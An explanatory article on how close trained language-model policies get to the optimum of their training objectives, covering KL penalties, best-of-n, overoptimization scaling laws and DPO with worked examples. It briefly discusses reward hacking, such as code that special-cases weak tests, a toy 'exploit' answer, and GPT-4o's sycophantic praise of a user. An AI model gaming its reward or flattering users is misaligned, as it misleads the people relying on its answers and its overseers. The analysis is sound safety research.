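# How close trained AI policies come to the optimum of their training objectives

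## Training objectives, policies and what counts as their optimum

Reinforcement learning scores an AI system's actions with a number called the reward, then changes the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In theory, each reward has a best possible behavior, which researchers call optimal, but training stops short of it. How far short is hard to estimate, partly because "best possible" has at least three meanings for today's language models, and a system can be close to the optimum in one sense and far from it in another.

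### Policies and rewards

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The learner starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many trials, shifts toward whatever has earned more reward. One possible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off above it. Lambert points out that this may not be the best policy, because that depends on how the room heats and cools. If the heater is a radiator that stays hot for an hour, a policy that turns it off early might well earn more.

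The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to increase. Here it is expected reward, which is the total reward a policy collects, averaged over possible random outcomes. Because the objective is a total, the best action may not be the one that earns the most immediately. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that relays phone signals on a low battery. Hovering over the crowd earns the most right now, but flying off to recharge may earn more over the whole mission. The optimality gap of a policy π is J* − J(π), where J(π) is the policy's expected reward and J* is the highest expected reward any policy could have.

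A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, is already a policy before reward training. It has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it assigns some probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action. Reward training shifts those probabilities. Unlike in the thermostat example, the learner starts out competent, and its developers usually want to keep most of what it can already do.

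### Where the reward comes from

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. So developers collect comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

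The usual assumption is that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer with a reward one point higher should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, so a learned reward has no natural zero. This makes it meaningful to say that a policy is half a point short of the optimum, but not that it gets 95% of the maximum reward.

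Reward models make mistakes, and a policy that trains hard against one can drift toward answers that score well only because of those mistakes. Developers therefore tend to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before reward training:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is calculated by dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the policy's own answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Lambert reports that most training from human preferences still used this penalty as of 2026.

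*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Its simple loss raises the probability of the preferred answer against the rejected one, each measured relative to the reference policy. Liu and colleagues show that DPO follows from the same penalized objective. In theory, DPO and training with a reward model therefore have the same optimum if human preferences follow the formula above. With limited data and imperfect networks, the two methods can produce different policies.

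Some tasks need no human judge because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or check a formal proof. Training on the results of such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) writes that a model learns form from imitating examples, taste from a learned judge, and judgment from a program that checks the result. RLVR methods differ in how they treat the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some recent work drops it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Two laboratories could therefore train on the same problems with the same checker but have different optima, if only one of them keeps the penalty.

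Finished models are trained on a mix of these objectives. In the recipe that DeepSeek published for its R1 model, which Lambert summarizes, the model first imitates more than 100,000 samples of reasoning. It then goes through a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable answers, more imitation, and a final round of reinforcement learning that combines checked answers with preference reward models. Leading chatbots by 2026 go through many such rounds. The final model has no single objective to be graded against, so an optimality gap makes sense only for one stage of training and the reward used in it.

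### Why the reward is only a proxy

Designers want a chatbot to give something like useful and truthful answers to the people who will use it. Training uses a number, the proxy reward, which captures that goal imperfectly for several reasons. Paid raters in a controlled setting stand in for users, and the raters disagree with each other. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early projects, one of them InstructGPT, in which raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time. The reward model then imitates those raters imperfectly. Lambert lists some of the results, including long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare word fragments that a model repeats because they happen to raise the score. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the chatbot so sycophantic that it praised a user who claimed to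 be both a god and a prophet.

Programs that check answers are much harder to fool than learned judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says they remove reward-model error entirely, except when an answer passes the check without being correct, for instance code that exploits weak tests. Like a learned judge, a test suite is a stand-in for the real goal, in this case a working program. A model that earns full marks by special-casing the tests has exploited a flaw in that stand-in, which researchers call reward hacking. Bista describes the result of a badly designed reward as "mathematically optimal but practically wrong", and this applies equally to learned judges and test suites.

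A model can therefore disappoint its designers because the target was wrong or because training failed to reach it. Korbak and colleagues insist on distinguishing these two failures, and the optimality gap concerns only the second. A small gap is evidence that the training method worked, but whether the resulting model is good depends on the reward.

### Three optima and one small example

In an invented example, a prompt has three possible answers. The honest answer gets a reward of 0.8, and the reference policy gives it 20% of the time. A mediocre answer gets 0.5, and the reference policy gives it 79.9% of the time. The third answer is an exploit that is worthless to the user but gets the full 1.0 because of a flaw in the reward. The reference policy gives it 0.1% of the time.

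The unregularized optimum is the policy with the highest expected reward when nothing penalizes change from the reference policy. In this example, it gives the exploit every time. The regularized optimum is the policy that best balances reward against the penalty. With β at 0.2, it gives mostly honest and mediocre answers, with a small probability of the exploit. Its exact probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. The reachable optimum is the best policy that a given training method, network and dataset could produce. For a learner that has no penalty and never samples the exploit, this policy gives the honest answer every time.

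| Policy | Honest | Mediocre | Exploit | Expected reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Unregularized optimum | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Regularized optimum | 52% | 47% | 0.7% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Learner that never meets the exploit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The learner in the last row gives the honest answer 100% of the time. On the unregularized objective, it scores 0.20 below the optimum, while the regularized optimum scores 0.34 below. On the penalized objective, it scores 0.13 below the optimum and worse than the reference policy, which has had no reward training. The designers would presumably choose this policy over the other three, even though it isn't the optimum of either objective.

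Korbak and colleagues point out that without regularization, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or spreads it over several if they tie. Ties are normal when answers are checked for correctness, because every correct answer earns the same reward. Any policy that is always right is then optimal, whether it produces one proof or fifty different ones. Adding a KL penalty makes the optimum unique. As the penalty's weight shrinks toward zero, this optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged.

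The reachable optimum is the hardest of the three to specify because it depends on details of the run. A learner that draws 500 answers from the reference policy in the example has about a 61% chance of never sampling the exploit. If it does sample the exploit and there is no penalty, the objective favors moving to it. Bista notes more generally that an agent that keeps choosing the same action may never discover a better one. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may also be unable to produce the ideal mixture of answers under any setting of its parameters.

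We also can't infer the reachable optimum from the starting model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, had failed to solve in 256 attempts each. Some became solvable during training on checked answers, while the model lost the ability to solve other problems. What training can reach seems to expand in some ways and shrink in others as training goes on.

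How close training comes to the optimum matters for safety. Lambert calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that pulls every available gain in reward out of its environment. If that were literally true, today's models would already behave as their rewards favour, and testers could observe the effects of any flaws in those rewards. If training stops well short of the optimum, some good behaviour may survive only because the model has not yet reached a higher-scoring alternative, such as an exploit, and a successor trained harder on the same reward could lose that behaviour. Good behaviour in one model would then be weaker evidence about the next than developers might hope.

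### Which inputs, and average or worst case

A claim that a policy is nearly optimal is incomplete unless it names the distribution of prompts as well as the optimum. The standard objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, averages reward over a distribution of prompts, so behavior on prompts outside that distribution does not affect it. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, had its reinforcement learning stage on mathematics prompts only and kept its abilities across a broad range of other tasks. The reward in that stage did not measure those other abilities, so a policy could be exactly optimal on the mathematics prompts and still give any response, good or bad, to a request for medical advice.

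An average score also doesn't show where a policy falls short. Suppose the best possible policy earns 1.0 on each of 10,000 prompts and a trained policy averages 0.999. The trained policy may lose 0.001 on every prompt, which is too little to notice, or it may score 1.0 on 9,990 prompts and zero on the other ten. The two cases are equally close to optimal on average, but worst-case optimality depends on the largest gap on any single prompt, which is 0.001 in the first case and 1.0, the largest possible, in the second.

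Which standard fits depends on who chooses the inputs. The average is a reasonable guide for ordinary users, at least while their questions resemble the training prompts. Someone trying to break the model will look for the ten prompts where it fails. The number of requests also matters. The regularized optimum in the example has an optimality gap of exactly zero, yet it gives the exploit 0.7% of the time, which is roughly 7,000 exploits in a million requests.

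## Measuring how strongly a policy has been optimized

Measuring an optimality gap requires knowing the best policy, and for most language models nobody does. It is much easier to measure how far a model has moved from its starting point, called the reference policy, because developers keep that policy and can run it and the trained model on the same prompts. Researchers therefore often describe a trained model by this distance. Several experiments since 2022 have also tracked how the real quality of the answers changes as the model moves away from its reference policy.

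### Optimization power in bits

The simplest measure looks only at results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by preference, then ask what fraction of them are at least as good as the one that actually happened. The smaller the fraction, the stronger the optimization:

optimization power = log₂(1 / fraction of outcomes at least this good)

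An outcome in the top half scores 1 bit. Each extra bit halves that fraction, so an outcome in the top 1/1024 scores 10 bits.

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which makes little sense for text because most strings of letters are gibberish. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default probability distribution instead, so the fraction becomes the chance of doing at least this well without optimization. For a language model, the natural default is the reference policy. A trained model's answer scores 10 bits if it beats all but one in 1,024 of the reference policy's answers. Some of any score is luck. Even the reference policy's own answers average 1.44 bits, because some rank near the top by chance.

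The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the second-best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring each outcome's value relative to the worst possible one, but then including a catastrophic outcome that never occurs can push the score toward zero.

This measure also doesn't account for effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of solar collectors around a star to power an endless search for evidence that the coin survived. It scores about 1 bit, because the goal had an even chance of coming true anyway. Another commenter distinguished power, which an observer can see in the results, from effort, which depends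 on how the search works. In reward training, likewise, a run that uses a lot of compute on an easy task may score very few bits.

### KL divergence

KL divergence is the log ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference's, averaged over the policy's own answers. It requires no ranking. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. If the policy gives some answer 40% of the time and the reference gives it 10% of the time, each appearance of that answer adds log 4, or 1.39 nats, to the sum being averaged. An answer's log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens (words or word fragments), so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

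The two measures are equal for a policy that keeps drawing answers from the reference until one is in the top 1/1024 by reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls this method rewind-and-repeat and shows that its KL from the reference is log(1/w), where w is the chance that a single draw passes the threshold. Here w is 1/1024, so the KL is 10 bits, or 6.93 nats. No policy can guarantee an answer in the top 1/1024 with a smaller KL.

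### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. The procedure leaves the network's parameters unchanged, but it is itself a policy, with its own probability for each answer. It is a useful standard of comparison because n alone controls how strongly it selects for reward.

Its KL has a short derivation. Arrange all possible answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of reward, and give each one a length equal to its probability under the reference. A draw from the reference is then a random point on the line, and best-of-n keeps the rightmost of n points. A single random point has density 1 everywhere, while the rightmost of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at position u. Its logarithm, log u, averages −1/n. So

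KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers treated this as the exact KL of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The calculation counts every point on the line as a separate outcome, even though all the points in one answer's segment produce the same text. Merging those points can never raise the KL, and often lowers it.

The paper's simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its KL divergence from the original model approaches log 2 (0.69 nats, or one bit) and never exceeds it. The formula, however, gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

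The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to repeat an answer. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference's most likely answer. This bound is negligible for a few draws of a long essay, but it is too large to be useful for "What is the capital of France?", where they found the formula already loose at about 20 draws from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They propose a better estimate that accounts for the selected answer's probability under the reference.

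They also prove that best-of-n beats a single reference answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If we draw n + 1 answers and use one as the reference, then without ties each is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is among the other n with probability n/(n + 1). Ties lower the win rate. In the two-answer example, it approaches only 75% as n grows, because half the time the reference also gives the good answer and ties.

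For n = 16, the formula gives log 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits, and the win rate is at most 16/17, or 94.1%.

| n | KL at most (nats) | KL at most (bits) | Win rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 99.998% |

Going from 16 draws to 1,000 adds less than six percentage points to the maximum win rate but more than triples the maximum KL. The win rate is measured with the same reward that selected the answer, so if that reward is a flawed proxy, a 94% win rate is compatible with no improvement for the user.

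### What happens to real quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment on that problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring real quality at many points along a training run would have required a huge number of human judgments, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" model, in place of humans. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

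Gold reward rose at first and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. This is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward with two fitted curves, in which d is the square root of the KL and the initial policy scores zero:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n curve, α is how quickly quality improves at the start, and β is how strongly further movement reduces that improvement. They play similar roles in the reinforcement learning curve. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in the training objective. The square root of KL is a natural scale for reinforcement learning because, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes d roughly proportional to the length of the run.

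Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results of their later experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) well. The reinforcement learning curve has weaker support. They picked it from several candidates because it fitted and extrapolated best, and it can't be right for very small movements because its slope at zero is infinite. They found no satisfactory curve for the proxy reward. The KL values on the horizontal axis for best-of-n may also be too high, because they calculated them with a formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound. For prompts with short answers, the policy had probably moved less than the plots suggest.

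Results for individual questions are much less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best out of 100 by proxy reward was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than "A sponge" but the gold model scored at −0.34. The best out of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

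### Where quality peaks

The best-of-n curve makes it easy to find the point at which further selection starts to hurt. Written out, the gold reward is αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at

d = α/2β

At that point the KL is α²/4β² and the gold reward is α²/4β.

If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats, or about best-of-1,400. Best-of-16 already reaches 0.99, almost four-fifths of the maximum. Past the peak, quality falls slowly as n grows. Best-of-60,000 still scores 1.16, and quality would not fall back to its starting level until d = 5, which would take about 200 billion draws.

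The corresponding peak for reinforcement learning is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is far more sensitive to the coefficients. With α = 1, the peak is at 7.4 nats when β = 0.5 and at 20 nats when β = 0.4. To stop training at the peak, a developer would need to know both coefficients precisely.

In the experiments, proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so it was still climbing when gold reward peaked and began to fall. A policy can therefore be overoptimized while still far from the proxy's optimum.

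Gold reward would never fall if the proxy were simply the gold reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. A fixed share of each proxy gain would be real, equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the combined variance of reward and noise. With equal variances, that share would be half. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline in gold reward to answers that are unlike the ones the proxy learned from. A proxy might learn, for instance, that longer answers are better, which is true within its training data but false for a ten-page answer.

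Larger proxies had a smaller β, and the trend was smooth enough to predict peak quality from proxy size. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. In theory, collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during the run should also help. If the curve restarts with each retraining, dividing a run into k equal stages adds βd log k to the final gold reward, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

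### Policy size, the penalty and the choice of method

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy reward and found little sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's flaws faster. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. This is mildly reassuring, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by 2026 standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

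At a given KL, a KL penalty during training let the policy earn more proxy reward but did not measurably increase its gold reward. The penalty's effect on gold reward was similar to that of stopping the run early. This result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Answers improved, and later got worse, at far higher KL under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. A KL of ten nats therefore represents a different amount of optimization for each method, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. Proxy reward worked better as a common scale. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

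### Methods that skip the reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method at seven penalty strengths. Instead of using a gold reward, they had GPT-4 judge whether a model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

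Win rates rose with KL and then fell, as in the earlier work. Many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The data support a rise and fall on the square-root scale but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

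Model size mattered more here. The 1-billion-parameter model started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it and, with IPO, hardly did so at all. This need not conflict with the earlier result on policy size, because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model. Making it larger changes both, and larger reward models were more robust in the earlier experiments too.

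Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons, which don't determine how much probability the policy gives to answers outside the dataset. Suppose a dataset contains two answers to a prompt, and each beats the other once. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does the same. The loss is therefore identical whether the policy gives each answer 50%, or gives each 1% and the remaining 98% to a third answer that no rater has seen. In their experiments, neither this loss nor a DPO model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers predicted the quality of its summaries well.

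### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but no clean rule for how much. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable improvement in gold reward is of the order of

√min(log M, K)

Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit.

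Their argument starts from the simplifying assumption that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy K nats from the reference can then improve average quality by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-16 comes close to this limit. It is 1.84 nats from the reference, so its gain can be at most 1.92σ, and the best of 16 draws averages 1.77σ above the mean.

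The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. At best, the policy can pick the top answer from those 2M, or from the fraction p of them that suit the prompt. The average value of the highest of n draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log n, which gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the combined limit, so for large budgets the bound can't be much too high.

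The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling M supports only about 0.69 nats more KL divergence. Past that budget, the policy is optimizing against parts of the proxy that the data did not determine.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model compared answers that a small Qwen model had written to 1,000 user prompts. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which reweights the pool of answers by an exponential function of the proxy reward and so approximates the regularized optimum.

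For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. This is good evidence that returns to extra comparisons diminish very quickly. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker, since a linear fit in log M explained 99.0%. The two are hard to tell apart because they are almost linear functions of each other between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favored √log M for the two larger proxies trained on noise-free labels, but not for the smallest.

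Including random disagreements in the labels reversed about a third of the 300,000 comparisons. The square-root law still accounted for 95% to 96% of the variation, though plain log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. Gold rewards for the four prompts examined did not follow a bell curve either, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not fully met.

The law also covers less than its formula might suggest. Because Aouad and colleagues took the best n for each proxy, their main experiment tested how the peak depends on M, but not what happens to a policy that goes past the peak. The formula levels off past the peak, whereas Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Aouad and colleagues did not use human judgments or train a policy, so it is still unknown whether the law holds for a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on real preferences.

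### Distance traveled and distance remaining

KL measures how far a policy has moved from its reference, in any direction. Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with a greeting that the reference uses once in 1,000 answers. The KL is then at least 6.9 nats, about the same as for best-of-2,700 sampling. If greetings do not affect the reward model's score, this change adds KL without raising the reward. Gao and colleagues make the same point about changes unrelated to the reward, and add that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially.

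At the other extreme is a yes-or-no task where the reference already has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. A policy that is always right earns the maximum reward, and it is only log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, from the reference. More training could move the policy further from the reference but could not raise its reward.

A policy's KL from the reference measures how far it has moved, but judging how far it still has to go requires knowing where the optimum is. The smallest KL at which a policy can reach the unregularized optimum is log(1/q), where q is the probability that the reference gives one of the highest-scoring answers. In the three-answer example from the previous section, the reference gives the exploit 0.1% of the time, so reaching the optimum requires a KL of at least 6.9 nats. The learner that always gives the honest answer has moved 1.6 nats. If the exploit did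 not exist, that learner would be at the optimum with the same KL, so its KL alone cannot show whether it has reached the optimum.

A policy may also be far from the optimum even though its KL has stopped rising. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible answers, in which the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. As n, the number of draws, increases, the KL of best-of-n soon levels off at about 1.4 nats because the policy returns the second-best answer almost every time. The KL is still close to that level at 100 draws, then climbs again as n approaches 10,000 and the best answer begins to appear. A policy that always gave the best answer would have a KL of 9.2 nats from the reference.

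## The shortfall in preference training, where the optimum has a formula

When the objective includes a KL penalty, the optimal policy has a formula that depends only on the reference policy, the reward and the penalty weight β. In small cases, we can therefore calculate exactly how far a trained policy falls short of the optimum. For real language models, one term in the formula is hard to estimate, and the evidence about their shortfall is less direct.

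### Deriving the optimum and the gap

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of answer y, ref(y) for the reference policy's, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / ref(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with calculus, by setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. Rearranging the objective gives the same answer and the optimality gap as well. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

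J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

The terms ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) are not probabilities, because they don't sum to 1. Call their sum Z. Dividing each term by Z gives a proper policy,

π*(y) = ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and moving Z out of the logarithm gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π* is the unique optimum, with value β log Z. Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, which makes the optimal value β log E[e^(r/β)]. Any other policy falls short by exactly

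J* − J(π) = β × KL(π ‖ π*)

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses this link between KL and the objective to track training. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls the identity a "standard fact". For many prompts, the overall gap is the average of the gaps for each prompt.

This KL measures the policy's distance from the optimum, rather than from the reference as in the previous section. Because it averages over the policy's own answers, it rises sharply if the policy gives answers that the optimum almost never gives, and much less if the policy omits some that the optimum does give. The learner in the first section always gave the honest answer, which the optimum gives 52.5% of the time, so its KL from the optimum is log(1/0.525), or about 0.64 nats. Multiplying by that example's β of 0.2 gives a gap of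 0.13, which matches the difference between the values in that section's table.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so the optimum can also be described token by token. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the optimal value of a half-written answer is β log E[e^(r/β)] over all the ways the reference might finish it. The optimal policy samples each next token in proportion to the reference's probability times e^(value/β), where the value is that of the answer with that token added. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the gap for a sequence of decisions as β times the sum of the KL divergences at each step, averaged over the policy's own runs. In principle this could show at which token a policy loses value, but calculating it would take fresh reference completions from every half-written answer.

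### A worked case

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reference is right 10% of the time, and β = 0.1. Each right answer then gets a weight of e^10, or about 22,026, and each wrong answer a weight of 1. Therefore

Z = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 22,026 ≈ 2,203.5

The optimum is right 2,202.6/2,203.5 = 99.96% of the time, and its value is 0.1 × log 2,203.5 = 0.770.

A trained policy might be right 80% of the time but keep the reference's relative frequencies among right answers and among wrong ones. Its KL from the reference is then 0.8 log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.9) = 1.363 nats, so its value is 0.8 − 0.1 × 1.363 = 0.664, which is 0.106 below the optimum. The identity gives the same shortfall, since the policy's KL from the optimum is 0.8 log(0.8/0.9996) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.00041) = 1.06 nats, and a tenth of that is 0.106.

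| Policy | Right answers | KL from reference (nats) | Value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.670 |
| Trained | 80% | 1.36 | 0.664 | 0.106 |
| Optimum | 99.96% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0 |

Training has achieved 84% of the available improvement over the reference. This figure is meaningful even for a learned reward with no natural zero, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the percentage.

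The gap depends on accuracy, on how the policy spreads its probability over the correct answers, and on β. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways to write the right answer, and the trained policy always uses the same one. It is still right 80% of the time, but its KL from the optimum rises by 0.8 log 100, or 3.7 nats, and its gap grows from 0.106 to 0.47. At β = 0.001, the original trained policy falls short by 0.199, almost exactly the difference in accuracy, because the penalty has little weight.

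Tang and colleagues describe a test of optimality that doesn't require Z. At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/ref(y)) is the same for every answer. In this example it is 0.770 for both right and wrong answers. For the trained policy it is 0.79 for right answers and 0.15 for wrong ones, so the policy should move further toward right answers. The test can't detect a shortfall in answers the policy never gives. The learner that always gives the honest answer passes because it has only one answer to test, although it is 0.13 below the optimum. Tang and colleagues exclude such cases from their proof by assuming that the policy assigns some probability to every answer the reference might give. A neural network normally does, but the test can still miss answers too rare to appear in a sample.

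They also turned the test into a training method, AGRO, and tried it on a toy problem with a known optimum, using answers drawn from the reference policy. AGRO's KL divergence from the optimum shrank toward zero. The standard method for this objective, adapted to the same data, did not converge to the optimum. Both methods had the same reward and answers, so the shortfall came from the standard method's update rule.

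### Estimating the optimal value by sampling

A policy's value is easy to estimate by drawing answers from it and averaging the reward minus the penalty. The optimal value, β log Z, is harder to estimate. Z is an average over the reference's answers, so we can estimate it by sampling the reference. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called A*-PO, which draws eight answers to each prompt, averages e^(r/β), takes the logarithm and multiplies by β. The method then trains the policy to make β log(π/ref) equal to the reward minus this estimate, as it would be at the optimum.

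This works well for training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with A*-PO scored 76.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, reached 74.4% and 73.2% and took almost twice as long. But Brantley and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the estimate and 0.001 for the training, so the estimate is not the optimal value of the training objective. For a problem that the reference solves 10% of the time, the optimal value is 0.25 when β is 0.5 and 0.998 when β is 0.001. Lowering the β used for the estimate improved results down to 1/8, and they suggest that going lower sets a target the model can't realistically reach.

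With a small β, eight draws are far too few to measure the gap. In the worked case, eight draws contain no right answer 43% of the time, and the estimated optimal value is then 0 instead of 0.770. When they contain exactly one, the estimate is 0.792.

This problem is much worse when successes are rarer. If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the optimum still solves it 95.7% of the time, and the optimal value is 0.314. An estimate of that value from eight draws is 0 in 99.2% of cases and at least 0.79 in the rest, so a policy that had learned nothing would usually appear optimal. It takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing even one right answer.

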